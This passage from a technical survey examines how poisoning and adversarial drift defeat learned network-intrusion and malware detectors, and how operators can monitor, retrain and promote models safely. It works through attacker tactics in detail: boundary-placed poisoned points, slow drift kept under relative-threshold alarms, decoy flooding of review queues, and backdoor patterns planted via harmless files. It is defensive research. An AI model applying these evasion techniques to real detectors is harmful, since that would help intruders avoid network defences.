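where each example $x_i$ is compared with the rest of its class. If only 30 of 1,000 normal connections are as unusual as the new one, its p-value for the normal class is 0.03.

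Transcend combines credibility, which is the p-value for the class that the detector predicts, with confidence, which is one minus the highest p-value for any other class. One of its scores multiplies the two. The invented examples below show how this score works when the detector predicts "normal".

| p-value, normal | p-value, attack | Credibility | Confidence | Product | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
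| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.39 | Typical normal traffic |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | Resembles both classes |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.03 | Resembles neither class |

The operator withholds predictions with a low score. A detector that cannot abstain could pass a connection as normal only because it doesn't look like a known attack.

Credibility is a p-value, so if the operator withholds every prediction with a credibility below 0.05, about 5 percent of ordinary traffic will be withheld even when nothing has changed. On a network with 100,000 connections a day, that leaves analysts about 5,000 to review each day. Most operators would have to set a much lower limit or review related connections in groups.

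A lower limit, however, makes poisoning easier. Suppose that the operator withholds anything with a p-value below $\tau$, that all ordinary traffic eventually enters the reference examples, and that an attacker supplies a share $a$ of them. The attacker's best approach is to make every inserted point at least as unusual as the current limit allows. The limit then settles where the fraction of ordinary traffic beyond it is

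$$\frac{\tau-a}{1-a}.$$

If ordinary traffic is normally distributed along the line towards the attacker's target and $\tau$ is 5 percent, the limit starts 1.64 standard deviations from the centre. An attacker who controls 2 percent of the data can push it to 1.87, and one who controls 4 percent can push it to 2.31. At 5 percent there is no limit, because the attacker's points make up the whole unusual tail. In this simple model, the share of the data an attacker needs to remove the limit equals the share of ordinary traffic the operator is willing to withhold, so the analysts' work doubles if the operator wants to double the share an attacker needs.

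### Distance in a learned representation

CADE (2021) uses a neural network called an autoencoder to convert each input into an internal code, then measures how far that code lies from the known classes. The autoencoder is trained with the usual reconstruction error and a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Distances between codes therefore reflect differences between classes better than distances between raw features do.

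For each class $i$, CADE averages the codes of the training examples to get a centroid and finds the median distance $\tilde d_i$ of those examples from it. A new input at distance $d_i$ receives the score

$$A_i=\frac{|d_i-\tilde d_i|}{s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is a measure of scale. The original CADE paper bases it on the median absolute deviation, the typical amount by which the examples' distances differ from $\tilde d_i$, whereas Yang and colleagues give it as a fixed multiple of $\tilde d_i$ itself. The input's overall score is the lowest of its class scores. It counts as drifting only if it is far from typical of every class.

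For example, if normal connections have a median distance of 1 and a scale of 0.2, a connection at distance 1.9 scores 4.5. If its score for the attack class is 9, its overall score is 4.5.

Kuppa and Le-Khac use a similar network for intrusion detection and add a measure of the distance between groups of inputs, on the theory that hostile inputs differ from ordinary traffic as a group even when each one lies close to some harmless example. Their monitor also collects drifting inputs and creates a new class when enough of them accumulate. They report high accuracy and robustness to adversarial drift on network data from 2018 and on a dataset of attackers' command-and-control traffic. They assume an attacker who can alter training data step by step but does not know the classifier's architecture, retraining schedule or defences. An attacker who can observe or guess the retraining schedule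 may do better.

### A second model that the attacker cannot query

A monitor that performs well under ordinary drift can still fail completely against an attacker. MD3, for example, counts the inputs that fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain, and signals drift when that number rises. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) report in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that, in their earlier tests, MD3 performed about as well as a monitor that received every label and gave fewer false alarms than one that compared distributions. But an attacker who has learned how the classifier behaves can send only inputs that it accepts with confidence. The number of uncertain inputs then stays the same, so MD3 doesn't signal drift.

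Sethi and Kantardzic propose Predict-Detect, which trains two classifiers on separate sets of features. The prediction model gives the system's answers, and the detection model stays hidden. The method ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to the two models, so that both can classify well. An attacker who sends test inputs and watches the answers can learn what the prediction model relies on, but learns nothing about the detection model.

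For example, suppose two features are both 1 in legitimate inputs and both 0 in malicious ones. If the prediction model uses both features, the attacker eventually discovers that both must be 1 and sends inputs identical to legitimate ones. If the model uses only the first, the attacker finds that changing the second makes no difference and may leave it at 0. If so, the output of the detection model, which uses the second feature, differs from that of the prediction model.

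The monitor keeps a running average of disagreement. With $\delta_t=1$ when the two models disagree on input $t$ and 0 otherwise,

$$P_t=\lambda P_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $N$ controls how quickly the average changes. An alarm follows when $P_t$ differs from its normal value by more than three standard deviations, both estimated from the training data. An analyst then labels a batch of inputs, and the system retrains only if those labels confirm a substantial fall in accuracy.

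Sethi and Kantardzic simulated evasion on four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent over a stream with one attack, for the version of Predict-Detect that redistributes the features each time it retrains.

| Data | No monitoring | MD3 | Predict-Detect | All inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2 | 74.2 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3 | 73.9 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
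| Phishing pages | 68.9 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

Predict-Detect detected every attack and needed labels for 2.5 percent of the inputs, while MD3 detected none. In a longer test with five successive attacks, Predict-Detect raised five alarms on each dataset. Redistributing the features improved accuracy but might reveal the hidden features to a patient attacker. Keeping the original division lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average in the longer test.

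These results concern evasion, and poisoning is harder for this design to detect. An attacker can insert harmless traffic that resembles his planned intrusion in all features, without knowing which model uses which. If the operator retrains both models on that traffic, they can change in the same way and continue to agree. The hidden model would be more useful against slow poisoning if the operator retrained it less often, or only on data from a trusted source, but ordinary drift would then also cause more disagreements.

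### Can a monitor tell hostile drift from ordinary drift?

None of the monitors so far distinguishes changes by who caused them. Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build one that follows ordinary drift and ignores hostile drift. They distinguish individual poisoned examples scattered through the stream from groups that form a coherent false pattern. The groups are harder to remove because each example has similar ones around it and so does not look like an outlier.

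The monitor uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It processes the stream in batches of 25 to 100 examples and measures the network's error in reproducing each batch. It then fits a line to these errors over time and tests statistically whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If it doesn't, the monitor signals drift.

Two changes protect the network from poisoned data. The first reduces the effect of examples with extreme errors on the network's weight updates. The second can switch off individual input features whose values look more like noise than data. In tests that removed these changes, the first helped more against scattered examples and the second helped more against false patterns.

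Korycki and Krawczyk tested the monitor on 12 data streams, including the old KDD Cup intrusion dataset and traffic from infected household devices. They changed the labels of 5 to 25 percent of the examples at random, or inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. They report that the classifier stayed accurate with their monitor, while five standard monitors failed and in the worst cases left it no better than guessing.

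The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper defines its main measure, "relative loss of robustness", as the fraction of performance lost to poisoning, so lower values should be better. Yet it treats the highest values as the best, and its own monitor scores 0.83 on the KDD Cup data, against 0.60 to 0.69 for the others. The figures may be the fraction retained, which would fit the accuracy plots the paper describes but contradict its definition.

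A more basic limitation is how the monitor separates real drift from adversarial drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real change becomes more common as the stream continues, whereas attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. That is reasonable for a burst of 250 examples, but slow poisoning lasts for months and its effect grows steadily, so by this criterion it looks like ordinary drift. The same criterion makes a legitimate service that appears only once a month look like an attack.

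### Attacks on CADE and Transcendent

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published tests of attacks that must evade both a classifier and a drift monitor. The classifier was a neural network that labels Windows or Android software as harmless or malicious, and the drift monitor was either CADE or Transcendent. Analysts examine the 500 inputs with the highest drift scores each month, which are about 8 percent of the Windows files and 12 percent of the Android ones. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the malware is not among those 500.

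The attacker knows a tenth of the original training data and trains his own models on it to work out which changes to make. He can only add to a file's features, because removing content might break the program. In the Windows data, only 17 of 2,381 features can change this way without damaging the program.

Without CADE, the evasion attacks fooled the classifier 71 to 100 percent of the time, and larger changes to the malware generally worked better. Once CADE was added, larger changes could make an attack less successful. They moved the malware across the classifier's boundary but also gave it feature values unlike any in the training data, which put it farther from the centroid of the harmless samples.

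Transcendent did not have the same advantage. In the version tested, an input's similarity to a class depends on how far it lies on that class's side of a boundary. Malware that an attacker has pushed deep into the harmless side therefore scores as very typical of harmless software, even if it is far from all real harmless software. On the Windows data, Transcendent was also much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal representation instead of one trained, like CADE's, to separate the classes. A monitor that uses the same representation as its detector is likely to make the same mistakes.

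The poisoning attack planted a backdoor by adding a pattern to harmless software, which analysts then correctly labelled as harmless. The attacker later added the same pattern to malware. Against the Windows classifier alone, 100 poisoned files, about 0.3 percent of the balanced training set, gave success rates of 87 to 100 percent. When the monitor was used as well, inserting more poisoned files could reduce the success rate. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to reconstruct many similar files and there is too little space for them near the harmless centroid, so it places files with the pattern further away.

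Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The average distance from the centroid was greater with the most poisoned files than with the fewest in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, monitor and attacker's model. It was smaller in all three combinations that used the larger autoencoder on the Windows data. Operators should not count on an attack failing because the attacker sends too many poisoned files.

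The study covers malware and a single retraining, so it cannot show how either monitor would respond to gradual drift over many cycles. All the files added at retraining also came from the attacker, which exaggerates the attacker's share. But the procedure that admits those files is realistic, and it can increase an attacker's share of the training data. Many systems choose the most drifted inputs for labelling and retraining because the model learns most from them. If 100 of the 6,200 files received in a month are an attacker's harmless but strange files, they make up 1.6 percent of the total. If the operator selects the 500 strangest files for retraining, the attacker's files can make up 20 percent of the new training data.

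Another weakness of a fixed review budget is that an input goes unreviewed whenever 500 others score higher, so an attacker could fill the list with strange but harmless decoys. Reviewing every input above a fixed score avoids this but makes the workload unpredictable. Limiting how many places one source can take in the list would help with both problems.

### A limit on what any such learner can guarantee

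Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, prove that some poisoning leaves a large class of learners without any guarantee of finding the right model. Their learner receives a sequence of $T$ datasets, called tasks, which for a detector correspond to retraining cycles. At each step it chooses new parameters $w_t$ that fit the current data without moving too far from the previous ones:

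$$w_t=\arg\min_w\Big\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big\}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the average error on the current data, and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the learner resists change in each direction. The defender may choose a new $H_t$ each time. The learner can no longer access earlier datasets, and the attacker knows the current model and data.

The theorem covers frequent attacks, in which the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$. If the poisoning shifts the data in a consistent direction, then for some problems no choice of $H_t$ can guarantee convergence to the correct model, even when the size of each shift is limited. The same holds for random poisoning with no average direction if the limit on its average squared size grows at least in proportion to $T$.

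The proof of the first part needs only a single number to estimate. Let the true value stay constant, and let the attacker add $\Delta$ to the data in every task. The learner's average error $m_t$ then follows

$$m_t=c_t\,m_{t-1}+(1-c_t)\,\Delta,$$

where $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the defender gives to the old model. After $T$ tasks,

$$m_T=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(m_0-\Delta).$$

If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$. If it does not, the learner never fully corrects its initial error, even when there is no attack. Making the learner less sensitive to poisoned data therefore also makes it less responsive to legitimate changes. Hu and Duan describe this as an identifiability problem, because poisoned data can be statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate shift.

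The theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that every detector will fail, and the example in its proof poisons every task. It also rules out convergence to the exact truth, but an operator does not need exact convergence. If the attacker shifts a random tenth of the tasks by $\Delta$ and the weights stay constant, the same calculation gives an average error of $0.1\Delta$, which never disappears but does not grow. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling describes the same kind of balance, and whether an intrusion passes still depends on how far away it is. The theorem does not cover a defender who keeps trusted old data or has outside information about which traffic is hostile.

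Hu and Duan also prove that defence works in two cases. In the first, the attacker poisons only a fixed number $K$ of tasks, however severely. Their defence compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the effect of all earlier ones, so earlier poisoning cannot hide a new attack or make a clean task look suspicious. If the resulting score is too high, the learner discards both updates. For linear models with poisoned labels and enough informative data, the remaining error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$. This bound is a hundred times larger for ten poisoned tasks than for one, but it shrinks towards zero as clean tasks accumulate.

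They tested this on two image datasets, each divided into 100 tasks, and poisoned ten of the tasks. The defence identified every attack. On the dataset where they used a pretrained model, accuracy stayed fairly stable under attack even without the defence, but the scores showed clear peaks. This is evidence that an operator should monitor the model's updates as well as its accuracy.

The practical version of this defence raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen multiple of its recent average. An attacker can avoid the alarm by raising the score slowly, because the average rises too. If the alarm requires twice the average of the last ten scores and the score grows by 5 percent per cycle, the score never exceeds 1.3 times the average, yet after 52 cycles it is more than 12 times its original value. A fixed reference avoids this problem, as it does for the window tests.

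In the second case, the attacker may poison every task, but the poisoning is limited in size and has no average direction. The defender then chooses $H_t$ to make the learner less sensitive along the directions the attacker would exploit. In a special case with stable data, the error falls roughly as $1/T$. Adversarial drift is frequent, limited in size and consistent in direction, so it fits neither case. Hu and Duan prove that no general guarantee is possible for this combination.

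### How long detection can take

How soon a monitor detects slow poisoning depends on how the network varies when it is not under attack. Suppose the operator records one score a week, such as the average anomaly score of normal traffic, and an attacker moves it by 0.1 standard deviations a week. The operator raises an alarm when the estimated movement exceeds three standard errors.

First, let ordinary variation be independent from week to week, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A high score this week then has no effect on next week's. The operator fits a straight line to $n$ weekly scores, and the standard error of its slope is about $\sigma\sqrt{12/n^3}$. The attack reaches the alarm level when

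$$0.1\,\sigma=3\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n^3}},$$

which gives $n\approx 22$ weeks.

Now suppose that ordinary changes last. Every week the network gains or loses services, users and software, and the score takes a random step of typical size $\sigma$ from wherever it was. After $n$ weeks, this random walk has typically moved the score by $\sigma\sqrt n$, while the attacker has moved it by $0.1\,\sigma n$. The attack now reaches three standard errors when

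$$0.1\,\sigma n=3\,\sigma\sqrt n,$$

or after 900 weeks, more than 17 years. In both cases this is when the expected signal equals the alarm level, so the chance of an alarm by then is only around one half.

If the intrusion passes once the score has moved by three standard deviations, the attacker needs 30 weeks. If the score's ordinary variation is independent from week to week, the alarm is likely to come about eight weeks before then. If the score follows a random walk, ordinary changes alone would typically move it by 5.5 standard deviations in that time, and the attacker's three would be indistinguishable from them.

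Moving more slowly lets the attacker shift the score further before being detected only if ordinary changes accumulate, as in a random walk. In that case, halving the speed quadruples the detection time and doubles the distance covered. If the variation is independent, halving the speed raises the expected detection time from 22 weeks to 35, but the score will have moved less by then, by about 1.8 standard deviations instead of 2.2.

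An operator can use a period of trusted history to check whether scores behave more like independent variation or a random walk. If the variation is independent, scores 16 weeks apart differ by about as much as scores one week apart. In a random walk, they typically differ by four times as much. Real networks probably combine the two, with some temporary changes and some permanent ones.

Reducing the size of the lasting changes helps a great deal, because detection time grows with its square:

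| Typical weekly step of the random walk, in units of $\sigma$ | Weeks to detect the same attack |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 225 |
| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 9 |

These figures leave out independent noise, which would lengthen detection times, especially the shortest. Subtracting the score of a comparable network that the attacker cannot reach can reduce the steps, because the effect of a software update on both networks then cancels out. If this removes four fifths of each ordinary step, the expected detection time falls from 900 weeks to 36. Separate scores for groups of users or machines can also help, because a change that comes from a few senders is easier to see in a group's score than in the total.

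### Which signals to monitor

No single signal covers every attack, and several are cheap enough to record at each retraining cycle.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent traffic compared with a fixed reference, by source | Which features and senders have changed | Ordinary drift also sets it off |
| Share of accepted traffic close to the detector's boundary | Inserted points placed to move the model efficiently | New services can look the same |
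| Number and sources of withheld predictions | Traffic the model does not know | An attacker can flood the analysts |
| Disagreement with an older or differently built model | Movement in one of the models | Models trained on the same poisoned data may move together |
| False alarms on a fixed set of trusted normal traffic | A displaced model | The set goes out of date |
| Scores of fixed known attacks | Movement towards accepting those attacks | It covers only the attacks in the set |

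The share of accepted points near the boundary is a useful warning sign because an attacker who wants to move a mean quickly has to put points there. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary connections fall in the outermost part of the accepted region. If an attacker supplies 5 percent of 10,000 connections and places them all there, the number in that part rises from about 100 to about 595. The attacker can avoid this by choosing less extreme points, but then each one moves the mean less. The signal is weak if the model uses a median, because ordinary-looking points move a median just as well.

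The last signal in the table comes closest to what the operator needs to know. The operator keeps a collection of recorded attacks, never trains on them, and runs all of them through every candidate model. Since the attacks stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the model. An intruder or ordinary drift, such as from a software update, can cause that change, but the operator does not have to establish which before acting, because a model that has begun to accept a known attack is dangerous in either case.

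The operator should record how far each attack lies beyond the alert threshold, not only whether it triggers an alert. The most distant of Kloft and Laskov's web attacks lies 0.18 radii beyond the boundary, and someone who controls 10 percent of the training data can reduce that margin by 0.11 radii. The detector would still flag the attack, so a pass-or-fail test would not reveal that more than 60 percent of the margin was gone. Comparing the margin with that of the first trusted model, as well as the previous model, reveals a loss that builds up in many small steps.

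Packet recordings are better for this purpose than stored feature values because they also test the software that computes the features. Since some attacks are far easier to hide than others, the collection should include the attacks closest to normal traffic and several variants of each. The operator should add new attacks without removing the old ones, so that results over time can still be compared on a fixed set. The operator should also keep the collection secret, because an attacker who knows its contents can try to design an intrusion unlike any of them.

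Replaying recorded attacks will usually miss a backdoor, because they lack the pattern that triggers it. The feature search that Spelter and colleagues propose is a better check for backdoors.

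## When to retrain and when to replace the running model

Updating the detector less often also gives a slow poisoner fewer chances to corrupt it. Whether this is wise depends on how quickly the detector becomes outdated, and researchers weigh the risks of poisoning and outdated detection differently.

*INSOMNIA* (Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for continuous updating. It called concept drift a core obstacle to learned intrusion detection and presented a detector that keeps updating as traffic changes. The detector keeps updates quick through active learning, which selects the most useful examples to learn from, and estimates labels automatically to reduce labelling work. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) goes further by combining drift detection and model updating in one automatic process.

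BAE Systems, however, warns that every retraining gives an attacker a chance to influence the model. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *METANOIA*, favour incremental learning because it reduces false alarms, but they list "avoid learning malicious behaviors" among its main challenges. BAE Systems still considers periodic retraining necessary, so the dispute is about how often to update and on what evidence.

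### How fast a frozen detector decays

Some detectors lose much of their value within a week. In *FlowXpert* (2025), a model trained on backbone traffic from 1 March 2021 still recognised 96.21 percent of benign connections in traffic from 8 March, but only 43.65 percent of malicious ones. By 22 March its performance on benign traffic had also dropped significantly.

A detector can do little better than guessing on traffic recorded ten years after its training data. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (2025) tested a random forest trained on 2011 traffic against traffic from January 2021. The forest's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random normal connection, was 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper also gives an AUC of 0.55 for a forest trained on 2021 data, so either the 2021 training date is a misprint or age is not the only problem.

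Detectors of malicious domain names show a similar range. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three models that recognise names generated by malware. Models trained on data from 2023 began with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years, so yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a deployed detector whose precision stayed within 3 percent on average for three weeks after training, although the decline became noticeable after 14 days. The system retrains daily because its budget allows, but the paper recommends retraining at least every two weeks.

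A model's detection rate can fall even when the model still distinguishes attacks from normal traffic. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a model on traffic from Monday to Thursday, froze it and replayed Friday's traffic. With three different feature sets, it detected only 8 to 18 percent of the attacks. For two of those sets, the AUC was still about 0.85, which means that attacks still tended to score higher than normal traffic, but most of their scores had fallen below the alert threshold. One day is very little time for a model to age, so unfamiliar attacks probably caused much of the drop.

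In such a case, the operator could try adjusting the threshold before retraining, which gives an attacker less to influence. But this doesn't always restore detection. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested an industrial detector trained on data from 2015. Recalibrating it with normal data from 2017 kept false alarms under control in 2019 but did not restore its ability to detect attacks. The paper concludes that retraining is the most reliable option.

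Updating can also improve a detector that already works well. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an anomaly detector on one day of benign traffic and tested it on a week of attacks. Its F1 score rose from 97.55 percent to 99.65 percent as they added more days of benign traffic.

### How often to train

Many systems run a single job that trains a model on the latest data and installs it. That job combines four choices that affect security differently: how often to train, whether outsiders can predict when, how much old data to keep, and whether the candidate model replaces the running one. Training a candidate takes computing time and perhaps labels, but a poisoned candidate can do no harm until somebody installs it. An operator can therefore train every day and replace the running model only when there is a good reason.

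If every candidate model goes into service, training less often slows an attacker down but barely increases the share of the data he needs. Suppose the mean-and-radius detector replaces its whole training set in each cycle and an attacker supplies a share $a$ of the new data. In the first cycle, he places all his points at the edge of the accepted region, which has radius $r$, and this moves the mean by $ar$. Over many cycles, the total shift approaches $ar/(1-a)$. With a 10 percent share, the first update moves the mean by 0.1 radii, and all later updates together add only 0.011.

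To reach the most distant of Kloft and Laskov's web attacks, 0.18 radii beyond the boundary, an attacker would need to supply 18 percent of the data if the model updated once and about 15.3 percent if it updated without limit. Updating rarely gives more protection when the target is far away and the attacker supplies nearly all the data. The mean moves by less than one radius per cycle, so reaching a target five radii out takes at least five cycles, or five days with daily updates and five years with yearly ones.

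Frequent replacement also leaves less time to check each candidate. A check that uses 32 labelled connections requires 384 labels a year with monthly replacement and 11,680 with daily replacement. Finding the attacks to label can take much longer than labelling them. If 1 percent of connections are attacks, an analyst choosing connections at random has to inspect about 1,600 to find 16 attacks.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the schedule

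BAE Systems advises against retraining at regular intervals because an attacker may learn the schedule, but it reports no experiment on this point. The concern is realistic because at least one published detector has an easily predicted schedule. *CyberSentinel* (2025) says its anomaly detector retrains every 30 days, although the scheduling command in the paper would run the job at 3 a.m. every Monday, which is just as easy to predict.

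Knowing the retraining schedule helps an attacker most when the detector trains on only a short period of traffic. Suppose the detector retrains weekly on one day's 10,000 connections and the attacker wants to supply 5 percent of them. If he knows the day, he sends 500 connections a week. If the operator chooses the day at random, the attacker has to send 500 every day, or 3,500 a week, to be sure of the same share, and the defender has seven days a week to notice the attack instead of one.

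Randomising the retraining day does not hinder an attacker who already sends 500 connections every day. If the detector trains on the whole week's traffic, the exact retraining time matters little even when an attacker sends everything at once.

Knowing the schedule also helps an attacker follow the model as it moves, because after each update he can place new points slightly further out. Without that information, he can keep using points at the edge of the original region. For the mean-and-radius detector, the push and pull then balance when

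$$a(r-m)=(1-a)m,$$

so that $m=ar$ instead of $ar/(1-a)$. With 10 percent of the data, the mean moves 0.1 radii instead of 0.111. Keeping the schedule secret therefore costs this attacker only a tenth of the distance, and he can avoid even that loss if blocked connections reveal when the detector has changed. Secrecy is more useful against distant targets, since points at the original edge can never move the mean by more than one radius.

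Irregular intervals also make the model slightly older on average. With an update every seven days, its average age is 3.5 days. If the intervals vary evenly from 1 to 13 days, the average rises to 4.5 days, because a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long interval. This increase is small, so BAE Systems' advice is reasonable, but it offers little protection against a continuous attack.

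Updates triggered by events are irregular too, but an attacker may be able to cause them. Fu and colleagues' system updates itself when the false-positive rate on analyst-checked traffic exceeds a threshold, and trains on those false positives. An attacker could send strange but harmless connections until the rate crosses the threshold, unless the operator limits how much one source can contribute to the rate.

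### How much old data to keep

Old examples are valuable when retraining detectors that learn from labelled attacks. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) tested a web-attack detector whose F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.465 when three new types of attack appeared. On a later test set, the original model scored 0.596, compared with 0.695 after retraining on only the new data and 0.811 after retraining on the old and new data together.

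Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, studied optical network attacks that disappear and later return. A model that keeps learning from new measurements can forget an attack while it is absent. They store past attack data, and when accuracy falls below a threshold, they replace normal measurements in the next batch with this data until attacks make up half the batch. In the abstract, they report a 37 percent reduction in average adaptation time, but in the introduction they attribute this figure to combining the method with a deeper neural network.

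Both results concern stored attacks. Stored normal traffic can describe services that no longer exist, and more history isn't always better. In *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, a neural network performed worse when it trained on samples from 2011, 2016 and 2021 together. An outsider's harmless points also end up in the stored normal traffic. A detector with a 30-day window discards the last of these points a month after the attack stops, whereas a detector that keeps everything continues to learn from all of them. Keeping everything slows an attack but doesn't reduce its maximum effect.

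It seems sensible to keep confirmed attacks for years and normal traffic for weeks or months. Rare legitimate events, such as annual backups, need a separate store that analysts have reviewed. An anomaly detector that trains only on normal traffic doesn't train on the stored attacks, but the operator can still use them to test candidate models.

Some detectors preserve old behaviour without keeping old data. Fu and colleagues' system describes normal traffic as rules, generates artificial examples from them and includes those examples in each update. This prevents the detector from forgetting legitimate services, but it could preserve a poisoned rule indefinitely. Analysts can read and delete the rules, so such a mistake is easier to repair than in most neural networks.

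### Why updates can look harmful

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines whether to install a candidate model. The researchers compared always installing the candidate with never updating, using the public datasets CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. In most of their tests, they simulated gradual drift by mixing a growing proportion of new traffic into old traffic. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of attacks detected and the percentage of normal traffic accepted.

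The first experiments made updating look dangerous, but the comparison put the candidate model at a disadvantage. Before training, the software scaled each candidate's features using values calculated once from the running model's original data, even if the new traffic had a very different range. The classifier, a support vector machine, compares connections by distance, so a badly scaled feature can distort the overall distance. The candidate also trained on only 512 examples per class, while the running model had trained on 2,000.

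The table shows how always updating changed balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never updating.

| Test | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 512 examples, old scaling | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Drift, 512 examples, candidate's own scaling | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| No drift, 512 examples, own scaling | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| No drift, 2,000 examples, own scaling | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

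When each candidate calculated its own scaling, the loss on ToN-IoT became a gain. Without drift, candidates with smaller training sets still performed worse because they had less data and nothing new to learn from it. That loss disappeared when the training sets were the same size.

Larger candidate training sets also helped under drift. Increasing the number of examples from 512 to 2,000 per class raised balanced accuracy by 0.53 points on CICIDS2017, 1.67 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.38 on ToN-IoT. These figures come from a repeat experiment that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran to prevent connections with identical features from appearing in both the training and test data. Before this correction, the gains were 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00 points. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, for example, the false-positive rate fell from 31.2 to 27.5 percent, while detection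 hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that both false-positive rates are far too high for practical use.

A simple check before installation compared the candidate with the running model on 32 labelled connections and rejected the candidate unless it did better. With the smaller candidates and no drift, the check reduced the average loss on CICIDS2017 from 1.70 points to 0.03. With equal training sets, it gave no clear average benefit. An operator should therefore give the candidate its own preprocessing and enough data before concluding that updates are harmful.

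A drift alarm alone is a poor reason to install a candidate. In 250 cases where an alarm led to retraining, the running model's recent loss of accuracy predicted whether the candidate would be better, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude, but the size of the drift score did not. These results come from the earlier setup with shared scaling and may change under fairer conditions, but they support checking a small labelled sample before acting on an alarm.

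### The time-ordered replays and the missing attacker

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also ran thirteen replays of recorded traffic in its original order. Always updating did no net harm in any of them. In the seven replays of the final series, it improved balanced accuracy by 0.88 to 36.07 points.

When a model trained on Wednesday's traffic in CICIDS2017 was tested on Friday's, its balanced accuracy without updates was 51.8 percent. Installing every candidate raised this by 35.29 points. The gain was 28.81 points with the check on a small labelled sample, but only 0.91 with the strictest rule, which required strong statistical evidence before each replacement. This is a strong reason not to make updates rare when the running model has clearly failed.

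But thirteen replays on a few benchmarks cannot show how often updates cause harm in practice. The researchers also could not replay ToN-IoT, the dataset on which updating had looked worst, because it has no timestamps.

More importantly, they do not model an attacker. They assume nobody manipulates the training data, drift alarms or labelled samples, and state that their checks are not defences against poisoning. In the closest test, they flipped up to 40 percent of the sample's labels at random. The check still avoided harm, but random errors are very different from an attempt to get one intrusion accepted.

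The finding that updates do no net harm therefore applies to ordinary drift. An attacker could make the detector accept a dangerous intrusion without much effect on its average accuracy. If this intrusion accounts for one in 500 attack connections in the test data, a candidate model that misses every instance loses 0.2 percentage points of detection rate and 0.1 points of balanced accuracy. A small reduction in false alarms would more than offset that loss. A sample with 16 attack connections has only about a 3 percent chance of including an example of the intrusion.

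Comparing the models on recent traffic can also favour a poisoned candidate. If the running model flags some of the attacker's harmless connections, analysts will correctly label them as normal. A candidate that has learned to accept those connections then scores better than the running model.

### A procedure for replacing the model

A safer procedure starts by running the candidate alongside the current model on live traffic for a few days. Only the current model raises alerts, and the operator records where the two disagree. The comparison exposes software faults and sudden increases in false alarms before they affect anyone. It usually misses slow poisoning, because each candidate differs only slightly from its predecessor.

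The operator then compares both models on trusted data that neither has trained on. This data should include reviewed normal traffic and recorded attacks, with separate results for each type of attack, because a model can have a good average even if it no longer detects one type. The comparison should also include recent labelled traffic, since the trusted data may not cover new services, but a better score on recent traffic shouldn't be a reason to accept worse detection of the recorded attacks.

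Comparing each candidate only with the running model lets small losses accumulate. Suppose the operator rejects any candidate whose detection rate on the recorded attacks is at least one percentage point below the running model's. An attacker who lowers the rate by half a point each week never triggers this rule, but after a year the rate has fallen by 26 points. Lowering the limit to half a point may not work, because ordinary differences between training runs can be just as large.

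Comparing each candidate with an old archived model solves this problem. If the operator allows candidates to score up to three points below the archived model, the seventh candidate in the same attack fails. The archive must contain the complete detector, including its preprocessing and threshold. Otherwise, the old model may perform badly for reasons unrelated to its age.

The operator can also run the archived model on current traffic and list the connections that it flags but the candidate accepts. The detector has learned to accept these connections since the archive date. Many will come from legitimate new services. Grouping the connections by source and server makes the list short enough for analysts to check for changes that no known service explains.

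The list grows as the network changes, so the operator occasionally needs a newer archived model. But replacing the old one outright would restart the count of small losses. If the operator switched models every quarter, with a three-point limit on losses each time, an attacker could remove 12 points in a year without breaking the rule. The operator should therefore keep the oldest trusted results on the recorded attacks as a permanent minimum, even after choosing a newer model to compare normal traffic.

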